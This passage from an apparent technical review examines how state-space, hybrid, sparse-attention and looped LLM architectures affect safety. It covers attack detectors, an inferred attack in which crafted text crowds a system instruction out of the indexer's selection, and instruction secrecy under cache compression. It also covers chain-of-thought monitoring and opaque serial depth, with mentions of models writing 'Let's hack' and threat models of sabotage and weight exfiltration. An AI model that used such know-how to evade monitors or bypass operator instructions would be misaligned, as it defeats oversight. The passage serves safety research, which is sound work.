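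The rates in real use could well be worse. The threshold in each row is the one that gave the best score in that test, but a company would have to set its threshold before it saw the attacks. The tests included no attempts to evade the detector and no documents other than résumés. Le Mercier and colleagues also did not test whether putting CLASP in front of a hybrid improved the hybrid's answers. At 1,032 tokens per second, CLASP checks a résumé in little more than a second, but it would need 16 minutes for a million-token context, the kind of input hybrids are meant for.

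*SpectralGuard*, which Bonetto (2026) developed alone, monitors the model as it runs by tracking how much of the state survives from one token to the next in every layer. Bonetto argues that a filter on the model's answers can't reliably substitute for this, because a model that has lost its memory may still write fluent text. In Bonetto's tests on Mamba-130M, a very small pure state-space model, the detector caught 98% of harmful prompts and flagged 6% of harmless ones. Against an attacker who knew how it worked, those rates were 80% and 10%. A simpler version that looked at only one layer barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, flagging 70% and 67% of them respectively. Bonetto ran only this simpler version on larger Mamba models, where it did no better.

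There are three reasons to distrust these numbers. The paper reports that Mamba-130M solves 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, about as many as OLMoE, which has over fifty times as many parameters, but a model as small as Mamba-130M should solve almost none. The average survival factor on harmless text is also inconsistent, at 0.98 in one experiment and about 0.9 in others on the same model. Finally, the harmless prompts in at least some of the tests were Wikipedia sentences, while the harmful ones did not read like normal prose, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise odd text. Monitoring the state is a sensible idea, but it needs a better test.

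### Does more attention protect a model?

Transformers should be less vulnerable because a full-attention cache keeps every earlier key and value, so new text can distract the model but can't erase what it stored. Le Mercier and colleagues rate the effect of disruptive text alone as negligible for transformers and high for pure state-space models. When the text comes with a hidden instruction, they rate the combined risk as medium for transformers and high for the other two kinds of model.

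The evidence on hybrids conflicts. The same summary rates the effect of disruptive text alone as negligible for them, but elsewhere the paper cites an earlier experiment in which such text made Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and full attention, collapse on retrieval tasks. Bonetto tested one hybrid, Zamba2-2.7B, and could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by the model's state, with an F1 score of 0.89 (flagging everything would score 0.67). But he notes that the attention layers partly mask the damage, which makes it hard to say how much worse the answers became. His comparison with a transformer, GPT-2, failed because a control based only on the prompts' wording separated the two kinds perfectly.

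Older work on images gives weak evidence that attention helps models resist attacks. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) trained small image classifiers to withstand tiny malicious changes to the pixels. With one training method, a state-space model with added attention classified 44% of altered images correctly, compared with 35% for Mamba. With another method and a stronger attack, the model with attention scored 26% and Mamba scored 33%. The model with attention also tended to overfit to the attacks it had trained on. These models had four layers and read pictures one pixel at a time, so I would not infer much from them about language models.

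To settle the matter, researchers could train several hybrids on the same data with different shares of full attention and expose them to the same disruptive text. The experiment should include Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, because the largest open hybrids use delta-rule layers, while the detectors were developed on Mamba and Mamba-2. Like Mamba layers, delta-rule layers of these two kinds compute from each token how much to forget, so they may also be vulnerable.

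## Sparse attention: which earlier text the model reads

A sparse attention layer keeps an entry for every token of the earlier text, or for every few tokens, instead of compressing the text into a fixed-size memory. For each new token, it reads only a small selection of these entries. An instruction from the start of a conversation therefore stays in storage, but it affects the output only if the model reads it when it is relevant. That depends largely on the indexer, the small network that selects the entries.

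### How the indexer selects

DeepSeek added an indexer to one of its existing models in September 2025. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, report that GLM-5 uses the same design. For each new token $t$, the indexer scores every earlier token $s$, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s), \qquad u_t = \text{Attn}\big(h_t,\ \{c_s : I_{t,s} \in \text{Top-2048}(I_{t,:})\}\big).$$

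The indexer has its own query $q_{t,j}$ for each of its $H$ heads and its own key $k_s$ for each earlier token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $w_{t,j}$ weights the heads. In the second formula, $h_t$ is the current token's vector, $c_s$ is the cached entry for token $s$, and $u_t$ is the output.

Suppose two indexer heads have weights 1 and 0.5, and negative products count as zero. A token from an early instruction gets products of 2 and −3, so its score is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A token from a recently opened file gets 1 and 4, so its score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If only one place is left, the layer reads the file token. The instruction token then gets an attention weight of exactly zero, whereas full attention would have given it some weight.

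In a text of 128,000 tokens, 2,048 tokens are 1.6% of the total. The layer reads any text of up to 2,048 tokens in full.

The indexer learns by imitating the main attention. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to minimise

$$L = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t \,\Vert\, \text{softmax}(I_t)\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the main attention's weights, added up over all heads and rescaled to sum to one. Adding up the heads might seem to disadvantage a token that only one head needs. But if one head out of 128 gives an instruction token 90% of its weight and the others ignore it, the token's share of $p_t$ is 0.7%. That is about 14 times the average share of 2,048 tokens, so an accurate indexer would still select it.

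In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. From then on, the indexer's loss covered only the tokens it had selected. The model's error in predicting text does not train the indexer at all, so the indexer gets no direct training signal when it skips an important token. It can only generalise from the tokens it did select.

On the model's page, DeepSeek reports that its sparse model lost almost no ability compared with its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, which has full attention. DeepSeek deliberately aligned how the two were trained. Both scored 85.0 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Among tests scored in percentages, the largest drop was 2.5 points, on a mathematics contest, and the largest gain was 2.9 points, on a web-browsing test in Chinese. On an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored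 four points higher. The comparison slightly favours the sparse model, because it started from its predecessor's checkpoint and trained on nearly a trillion more tokens.

### The two kinds of layer in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 compresses the text before reading it, and its layers alternate between two methods. One kind of layer merges every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects which entries to read. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. The table is calculated from the settings for V4-Pro in *DeepSeek-V4* and a context of one million tokens.

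| | Fourfold compression | 128-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Entries stored | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries read for each new token | 1,024 | all |
| Share of entries read | 0.4% | 100% |
| Recent tokens also read uncompressed | 128 | 128 |

The smaller V4-Flash selects only 512 entries, or 0.2%.

Both kinds of layer always read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. When processing a token, a layer can read only blocks that are already complete, so without this window it would miss the nearest earlier tokens in the same block. The window also helps because recent tokens usually matter most for predicting the next one.

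Each merged entry is a weighted average, with weights that the model computes from the tokens. In the fourfold layers, an entry also draws on the four tokens before its own, so it blends eight tokens. An instruction of 25 tokens fills six or seven entries, any of which the indexer may skip. In the 128-fold layers, the same instruction makes up about a fifth of a single entry. The model always has access to that entry, but the entry has only 512 numbers for 128 tokens. It might preserve the subject of an instruction while losing a detail such as "not" or "except on Fridays". DeepSeek hasn't published a test of this.

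About 30 of V4-Pro's 61 layers select which earlier text to read, and they select again for every token. An early instruction therefore has about 30,000 chances to be selected while the model writes a 1,000-token answer. But these chances aren't independent, because an instruction that seems irrelevant for one token will probably seem irrelevant for the next.

### What MiniMax's benchmarks missed

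MiniMax has been unusually open about why it replaced its linear-attention hybrids with full attention in M2, before it adopted sparse attention in M3. In a Hugging Face post, MiniMax (2025) reported that the hybrids were weak at multi-step reasoning, but that the tests developers relied on at the time did not reveal this. Those tests were MMLU, MATH, BBH (for reasoning) and LongBench (for long documents).

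The engineers built proxy measurements for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them too. But they didn't know whether these measurements would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. They had not run the experiments needed to find out, which would have been expensive. Software for linear attention was also immature.

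The post also suggests why sliding windows made M2 so much worse at finding things in long texts. Some attention heads search the whole text for a matching passage, and they form early in pretraining. Later training can hardly change them, so they stop working when engineers restrict them to a window. Engineers could leave full attention in those heads, but MiniMax considers it nearly impossible to identify them all.

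*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports results after fine-tuning, which are more relevant to safety. With windows, the score fell from 32.5 to 21.0 on a long customer-service task for a telephone company, and from 54.7 to 50.2 on the software test SWE-bench Verified. But the score rose from 23.1 to 27.2 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions in short prompts. A developer who tested instruction-following only on short prompts would have concluded that the windowed design, which needs less compute, was better.

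M3's sparse attention selects by content, so a head can still reach any part of the text. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe a layer that divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and scores each block by its best-matching token. The layer then reads the 16 highest-scoring blocks in full, always including the current block. That is 2,048 tokens, or 0.2% of a million-token text. Scoring by the best token should help the layer find short instructions, since one strong match brings in the whole block around it.

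Lai and colleagues tested the design in a matched comparison, which is rare in this field. They trained three models, each with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on three trillion tokens. The first used full attention throughout, and the second used sparse attention almost from the start. They trained the third with full attention for the first 2.6 trillion tokens, then converted it to sparse attention.

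| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens (retrieval) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128,000 tokens (mixed long tasks) | 46.5 | – | 45.9 |

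The last two rows show results after further training on long texts. RULER includes the task of counting common words, which had exposed the weakness of sliding windows. At 128,000 tokens, the score on this task and a similar one fell only from 46.4 to 45.0.

These results are good, and much better than those for sliding windows. However, the comparison covers only contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, while M3 accepts a million. The models were also compared only before fine-tuning, so agent tasks were measured only by how well the models predicted recorded text. With sliding windows, the losses on long agent tasks became clearest after fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues list reinforcement learning and use in agents as next steps, along with closing a "residual long-context retrieval gap", though their published scores hardly show such a gap. MiniMax says in its announcement of M3 that sparse attention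 matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities", which implies some exceptions.

MiniMax reports that at a million tokens M3 needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token. But an indexer still has to process the whole text, and in DeepSeek's original design it takes up 90% of an attention layer's time at that length, according to Zan and colleagues. Developers therefore want to reduce the indexer's computation, for example by letting several layers share one selection. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports how such shortcuts affect DeepSeek-V3.2. The fractions in the table seem to be the share of layers that make their own selection, and the other numbers are changes in score compared with the normal model.

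| Shortcut | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared selections, 1/8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Shared selections, 1/32 | −2.7 | −8.6 | −29.8 |
| Shared selections, 1/32, with distillation | −1.1 | −6.4 | −5.2 |
| Shared selections, 1/32, with distillation and the multi-layer indexer | −1.3 | −20.4 | −6.7 |

LongBench, one of the tests that had misled MiniMax, shows almost no damage in any of the four. The second row scores very badly on LongBench v2, while the fourth does worst on RULER. The test that exposes the damage depends on the shortcut, so a developer can't rely on one sensitive test for every design.

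Zan and colleagues report a milder case. They added a coarse first selection to a finished model to speed up its indexer. Most of the model's long-context scores changed by about a point or less, but its SWE-bench Verified score fell from 68.2 to 65.2.

Benchmarks can therefore miss what a model loses with a design that uses less compute. None of these comparisons measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests or obeys its instructions after hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a similar loss of safety could easily go unnoticed.

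### Can an instruction go unread?

There seems to be no published test of whether models trained with sparse attention overlook system instructions or early warnings more often than similar models with full attention. (A system instruction is text that the developer or operator puts before the conversation to govern the model's behaviour.)

The closest evidence is a case study by Zan and colleagues. They gave a model with sparse attention a prompt of about 6,000 tokens, containing a short task description, 78 nearly identical lines with a code in each, and a question about one of the codes. As the model processed the question, the indexer in one layer selected 58% of the tokens in the line needed to answer it, compared with 22% in an average line. It also selected heavily from the task description at the beginning of the prompt.

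That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The layer always reads the first 16 tokens and the last 1,024, and has room for 1,008 others. Those 1,008 tokens were about a fifth of the remaining text in this prompt, but would be about 0.1% in a million-token context. The test also used only one prompt, and the question repeated the key from the right line word for word.

Safety instructions often have less in common with the text they apply to. Suppose an operator tells an agent, "Never transfer money without asking me first." When the agent writes a payment command 600,000 tokens later, its query probably relates closely to money, so the indexer may well find the instruction. But suppose an early email warned that a supplier's account had been hacked. The agent would have to connect that warning with an invoice that mentions neither the hacking nor the email, and an indexer that selects text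 by resemblance could miss the warning.

Full attention does not guarantee that a model will follow an instruction either, because the model can give the instruction almost no weight. Zan and colleagues found that the selected tokens received 95 to 98% of the weight that full attention would have given to the whole text. The tokens that the indexer skips would therefore usually have had little influence. Sparse attention should matter most when the relevant information is spread thinly over many tokens, or when the indexer makes a mistake.

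It should also matter when the context contains a lot of relevant material. In a V4-Pro layer with an indexer, 1,024 higher-scoring entries, or about 4,100 tokens of text, are enough to exclude an instruction completely. An agent working on payment software could easily have that much text about payments in its context. An attacker could also write such text on purpose, although it would have to outscore the instruction in many layers. In full attention, the same text would reduce the instruction's weight but could not make it zero. This attack is inferred from the design, and nobody seems to have tried it.

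Some indirect evidence comes from research on cache compression, which saves memory by deleting some of the stored keys and values. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five deletion methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as which language to answer in. As the methods deleted more, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others, and they gave no sign that they were ignoring part of the prompt.

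Their main experiment used system prompts that combined a directive about how to answer with a defence that told the model not to reveal its instructions. A user then asked to see the instructions. With little deletion, the models mostly kept them secret. As deletion increased, they still followed the directive well but increasingly revealed it. With very heavy deletion they revealed less again, because too little of the text was left for them to repeat.

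This happened largely because most deletion methods removed more of the defence than of the directive when the defence came first. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order, the models kept the secret better but followed the directive less well. Two simple changes helped: protecting selected words from deletion, and forcing the method to keep a similar share of each instruction.

These results may not carry over to sparse attention, for three reasons. Deletion is permanent, while an indexer that skips an instruction for one token can select it for the next. Chen and colleagues also deleted entries before the user's question arrived, whereas an indexer selects entries based on the question, and a request to reveal the instructions would probably make it select the defence. Finally, their models were trained with full attention and never adapted to missing entries, while V4 and M3 had sparse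 attention for most of their training. Like deletion, though, sparse attention can probably keep most of what matters for the task and still lose the one sentence that restricts how to do it, which an average score would hardly show.

A developer could make the model read the system prompt every time. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a method that does this. The model writes down whether it needs the whole context, one labelled section or only its own recent output, and the software hides everything else except the system text, the question and the instructions. But if a document contains a warning, the model can't see it while focusing on another section.

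In DeepSeek's design, a 2,000-token system prompt would fill 500 entries, about half the number a V4-Pro layer selects. A developer would have to enlarge the selection or protect only the most important sentences.

The missing experiment could use the three models that Lai and colleagues trained, after some instruction training. Researchers could put a rule at the start of contexts of different lengths, fill the rest with related material, and count how often each model breaks the rule. They could then force the indexer to select the rule. If violations dropped to the level of the full-attention model, they would know that selection had caused the extra violations.

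### An error that short tests can't find

On 17 November 2025, at least six weeks after first evaluating the model, DeepSeek announced that the demonstration code for V3.2's experimental version had contained an error in the indexer. The error concerned rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its vector. In a vector of four numbers, V3.2's main attention pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth, while its indexer pairs the first with the third and the second with the fourth. The demonstration code had used the same pairing for both components.

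DeepSeek says this could have degraded performance but doesn't say by how much. The error doesn't cause a crash. The indexer still returns 2,048 tokens, though not the best ones, and the main attention processes them correctly, so the model probably keeps writing fluent text. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the error has no effect because the layer attends to every token. A quick check with short questions would therefore miss it, as would most refusal tests, whose prompts are typically short.

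The same kind of error then recurred in vLLM-Ascend, software for running models on Huawei's chips. Contributors had already corrected it there, but a later change accidentally removed the correction. rjg-lyh (2026) restored it in March with a bug fix titled *Fix ds indexer accuracy problem caused by k rope*. So a developer may test a model's long-context behaviour carefully and still have no control over what the indexer does on other people's servers.

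Operators could guard against this by occasionally running full attention alongside the sparse version on a few long prompts and measuring what share of the full attention's weight falls on the selected tokens. A sudden drop in that share after a software update would reveal an error that might not show in the model's answers. Lai and colleagues track a similar number during training.

### The selection as a record of what the model read

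Sparse attention gives investigators an explicit list of what each layer read. If an agent deletes a database despite an instruction not to, investigators can check whether any layer selected the instruction while the agent was writing the command. Full attention gives every token some weight, so investigators would have to decide how small a token's weight must be to count as not reading it.

The list shows what a layer did not read more reliably than what it used. Zan and colleagues compared the indexer's 2,048 selected tokens with the 2,048 that would have had the largest weights under full attention. Only 56 to 66% were the same, although the selected tokens covered nearly all the weight. Many selected tokens therefore carry little weight, and a sentence's presence on the list is weak evidence that it mattered. To find out whether it did, the investigators would also need the attention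 weights within the selection, or would have to remove the sentence and see whether the output changes.

A sentence that is absent from every list may still have influenced the output. An earlier token may have read the sentence and stored information derived from it in its own entry, which the later token then read. In V4, the 128-fold layers also read a coarse version of all the earlier text. When several layers share one selection, as in the LongCat design, the list may suit one layer better than the others.

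Storing the full record would take a lot of space. At four bytes per choice, 30 layers with 1,024 choices each produce about 120 kilobytes per token, or nearly 4 gigabytes for an answer of 32,000 tokens. That is about 80 times as much as a record of expert choices in a typical MoE model. Saving the selections only at important moments, such as when an agent is about to use a tool, would be more practical. M3's record would be smaller because it lists blocks of 128 tokens, but it wouldn't show which sentence in a block the layer attended to.

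Having a model declare what it will read produces a shorter record that people can understand directly. The software enforces each declaration, so when the model declares that it is reading section 12, the other sections are hidden from it. The model may still retain what it wrote about them earlier.

Attention weights can mislead in both sparse and full attention. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it. In that case, models often learn to put the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. An analyst who sees heavy attention to the start of a prompt might wrongly conclude that the model is using its system instructions.

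One remedy is to let the layer turn its output down. It multiplies the attention output $y$, number by number, by gates between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token's vector $x$:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(xW).$$

*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which such gates cut the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5%. Alibaba has since used these gates in Qwen3-Next. DeepSeek-V4 addresses the problem by adding a learned number to the denominator of the attention formula, so that the weights can sum to less than one. For example, if two entries each contribute 1 to the denominator and the learned number contributes 8, each entry gets a weight of 0.1 and the weights sum to 0.2.

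Both changes should make attention patterns easier to read, because the remaining weight is more likely to reflect what the layer looked up. But with gates, the weights no longer show how much an entry contributed. The average gate in those experiments was about 0.12, and a token that receives half of a head's attention may add almost nothing to the output if the gates are nearly closed. An analyst therefore has to record the gates along with the weights.

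## How much reasoning each design can do without writing it down

Overseers depend on the chain of thought for everyday supervision and seldom study attention weights or gates. The chain of thought is the text a model writes as it reasons, before it answers. A monitor, usually another language model, reads this text and flags signs that the model plans to cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions. Many monitors also see the model's actions. Reading the text helps only if it contains the important reasoning, and the model's architecture limits how much reasoning it can do outside the text.

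### Why a transformer has to write

In a transformer, information moves up from layer to layer and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It can't move back down, so what layer 40 computes at one token can't reach layer 3 at the next token unless the model writes it out.

Suppose a calculation takes 200 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and a layer can do at most one step. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in one pass, and then it has to produce a token. If that token records an intermediate result, the next pass starts at the bottom layer with the result in its input and can do 60 more steps. The calculation needs at least four passes, so the model has to write at least three intermediate results before the answer.

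Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* on this limit. They argue that a model must reason in text when a task takes enough serial steps, and that many of the worst things a model could do, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of a company, probably take that many. On easier tasks, models often reason in text only out of habit. Monitors have caught some of them writing "Let's hack", but further training could remove the habit.

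The limit guarantees only that some information passes through the text. People can understand the text because models learn in pretraining to use words roughly as people do, and heavy reinforcement learning could weaken that similarity. A harmful decision could also be simple enough for a model to compute between one token and the next, without writing any of the reasoning down.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't solve some sequential problems on arbitrarily long inputs. One example is working out whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. The paper also proves that a transformer can solve this problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. That logarithm only doubles between a thousand tokens and a million, so a modest increase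 in depth can let a transformer handle much longer inputs.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a model as a circuit of gates that each take at most two numbers, and measures its depth as the number of gates on the longest path. Counting layers is a poorer way to compare designs, because a layer can contain almost anything. Adding eight numbers takes three levels of gates, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up. A neuron with four inputs has a depth of 4, because it takes one level to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the products and one to apply the nonlinear function.

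The same function can have many circuits, so they define its depth by the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ computes } f}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{length}(P).$$

Here $P$ is a path through circuit $C$, and $C$ must not be vastly larger than the model, since otherwise a gigantic lookup table would count as a circuit. Nobody can find the minimum for a large model, so all published depths are upper bounds.

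Opaque serial depth is the longest such path that doesn't pass through anything people can read. In an ordinary language model, people can read the tokens, so the opaque depth of a whole answer is the depth of one pass through the layers.

The table gives the bounds for a model with $L$ layers and vectors of length $D$ on a text of $T$ tokens. The last column shows how they compare when $L = 60$, $D = 8{,}192$ and $T = 131{,}072$, ignoring constant factors.

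| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, dense or MoE | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | 1,800 |
| General recurrent network | $O((L+T)\log D)$ | 1.7 million |
| Latent reasoning with $C$ unwritten steps | $O(L\,C(\log T + \log D))$ | 18 million for 10,000 steps |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | none | – |

In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into the bottom layer instead of choosing a token, so each step adds a full pass to the path. The last row describes a model that can repeatedly read stored activations, process them further and write them back.

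### Do mixture-of-experts models have less depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a calculator that computes a bound on opaque depth from a model's code. The bound was 4,096 for an MoE model with 11 billion active parameters out of 91 billion, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. Their more careful calculation by hand gave 8,754 for Gemma. They conclude that MoE models likely have less opaque depth than dense ones.

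The comparison is weak evidence for this. It used texts of only 512 tokens for the MoE design and the maximum length for Gemma 3 12B. That difference matters little, because by the paper's own formula Gemma's hand-calculated depth would still be 8,626 at 512 tokens. The number of layers matters much more, since the MoE model has 28 and Gemma has 48. The MoE model still has fewer levels per layer, about 146 against 235, but part of that gap probably reflects Gemma's greater width and extra normalisation steps.

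Routing should hardly change the depth. Suppose eight active experts of 1,024 neurons each replace one feed-forward network with 8,192 neurons. The dense network's final sum takes 13 levels. In the MoE layer, each expert's sum takes 10 levels and adding the eight results takes 3 more, for the same total. The router adds a few levels. MoE layers can reduce depth indirectly, since a developer can add experts instead of layers, but the large open models still have many layers, with 61 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 93 in Kimi K3. At 146 levels per layer, a 61-layer MoE would have a depth of about 8,900, more than twice that of the published example.

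### A version that companies could report

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed the idea into a figure that companies could publish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the user to judge which parts of a computation people can read. Redwood replaces most of this judgement with rules about how the developer built the model. To count as readable, a token must be one the model first learned from human material such as text or code. The developer must not have added new symbols without human meaning, or modified the model to use existing ones as a different kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the token, because that would adjust it like any other internal number.

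Ordinary reinforcement learning never disqualifies a token under these rules, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood accepts this so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains the model. But a low depth therefore doesn't guarantee a legible chain of thought.

Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

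$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big).$$

Most of the total comes from the large sums in the matrix multiplications, and the term with $T$ comes from attention's sum over the text. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the total is 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Increasing the text to a million tokens raises the total only to 5,340, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

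For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, and Redwood's detailed count gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used stricter gates and got 4,490 for the same model, so figures from the two methods can't be compared directly.

Depth has grown slowly in ordinary transformers. In the open models Redwood examined, it rose with roughly the fourth root of active parameters, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many. Redwood estimates that depth would double every three to four years if training compute kept growing at its current rate. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, but the 60-layer model above would reach 5.16 million if it took 1,000 latent steps.

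### Why linear recurrence adds so little

Kimi K3 passes a memory from token to token in 69 of its 93 layers, without writing it as text. The bound for general recurrent networks would therefore give a depth of about 13 million for a text of a million tokens. Redwood's figure is below 17,000, because linear attention is a kind of recurrence that a circuit can compute mostly in parallel.

Suppose the memory is a single number $h$. The first token changes it to $0.5h + 3$, and the second token multiplies the result by 0.8 and adds 1. Together they change $h$ to $0.8(0.5h+3)+1 = 0.4h + 3.4$. This combined update has the same form, and the circuit can compute it without knowing $h$. It can therefore merge the updates from tokens 1 and 2 while it merges those from tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. Eight tokens take three rounds and a million take 20. Programmers call this a parallel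 scan.

The trick also works for the matrix memory of linear attention. If token $t$ changes the memory $S$ to $S A_t + B_t$, then two updates merge into one as follows:

$$(A_1, B_1)\ \text{then}\ (A_2, B_2) \;=\; (A_1 A_2,\; B_1 A_2 + B_2).$$

Merging two updates into a single simple one depends on $A_t$ and $B_t$ coming from the token's vector and not from the memory. An older recurrent network passes its memory through a nonlinear function at every token, so its updates don't merge this way, and the circuit has to go through the tokens in order.

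These models usually update their memory one token at a time when generating text. That doesn't increase their depth, because depth depends on the function and not on how a particular program computes it. A function that a shallow circuit can compute doesn't need a long chain of serial reasoning.

The number of levels a merge needs varies between designs. Each component of Mamba's memory has its own factor, so merging two updates takes little more than a multiplication and an addition. The delta rule in Kimi K3, which replaces what the memory holds under a key, makes $A_t$ a full matrix. Merging two updates then requires multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices. Each entry of the result is a sum of 128 products, which takes eight levels to compute. Twenty rounds of merging therefore add about 160 levels in each delta-rule layer, compared with 20 for the sum over the text in a full-attention layer.

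Redwood calls K3's extra depth "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, but probably less concerning than the same depth from additional layers. This seems right, because most of the 160 levels do fixed arithmetic that merges updates, whereas additional layers would each add new learned processing. The extra depth could still be useful to the model, given what logarithmic depth can do in theory. But MiniMax's hybrids, which used a different linear-attention layer from K3's, were worse at multi-step reasoning than full attention, so a larger depth figure doesn't necessarily mean a model reasons better internally.

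### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misleading figure

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has an unusually high depth under Redwood's definition, but for a much less interesting reason. The model mixes its four parallel streams with a four-by-four table of weights, in which every row and every column should sum to one. To get there, it alternates between rescaling the rows and rescaling the columns, repeating the process because each correction disturbs the previous one. For example, if a smaller table has rows (1, 3) and (1, 1), rescaling the rows gives (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5). Rescaling the columns then gives (0.33, 0.6) and (0.67, 0.4), and the rows now sum to 0.93 and 1.07.

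Each of these normalisations adds 100 levels, and each of the 61 layers has two, so together they add 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 levels. But each works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning worth monitoring. Redwood attributes the high figure to a flaw in its definition.

The normalisations don't explain all of the extra depth. Redwood reports that the longest path is only 25% shorter without them, which still leaves at least 9,150 levels. The formula gives about 5,400 for a standard transformer with 61 layers, a million tokens and a width of up to 8,192. The normalisations probably run alongside the layer's main computation, so removing them leaves the next-longest path. Some of the remaining depth may come from the indexer, which has to rank up to 250,000 entries. Comparing that many in pairs takes at least 18 levels. Ranking also takes little computation,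 so Redwood's conclusion may well hold, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it. Redwood suggests that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers more than once before it produces an output. Raschka describes two open examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 layers, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. A looped model stores only one set of weights, but it does as much computation as a model of the same effective depth whose layers are all different, and it needs a separate key-value cache for each pass.

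Under Redwood's definition, looping the whole stack $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$. A 30-layer stack that runs twice has a depth of 5,160, the same as the ordinary 60-layer model in the example above. Raschka therefore argues that looping doesn't in itself hide reasoning any more than extra layers would. The looped model still has to write a token after a fixed amount of computation.

An exception is a model in which the first pass on a new token can read keys and values that the last pass on an earlier token wrote. Information can then return from late in the computation to an early point without going through text, and it can do so again at every token. The opaque depth would therefore grow with the length of the text, however few loops the model used. Separate caches for each pass prevent this. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between passes, which halved the cache's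 size, but the model performed worse.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI researchers objected that the report had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. Raschka thinks it is highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it.

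OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If OpenAI counts depth as Redwood does, this rules out thousands of latent steps per token. Outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, though, and Pachocki didn't say how OpenAI measures depth or whether the passes share a cache. Redwood also points out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessor, an increase that would take several years of ordinary scaling.

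Depth could also rise later. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from just after the report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and be able to raise it with little effort. An ordinary transformer can't be deepened this way, because adding layers requires more training. If a company raised the number of loops in the 30-layer stack from two to eight, its depth would go from 5,160 to 20,640, higher than any open model in Redwood's survey.

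Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, works with an adjustable number of loops. It was trained with varying numbers of them and can run with 64. According to Raschka, its scores on a common-sense test level off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefit from more.

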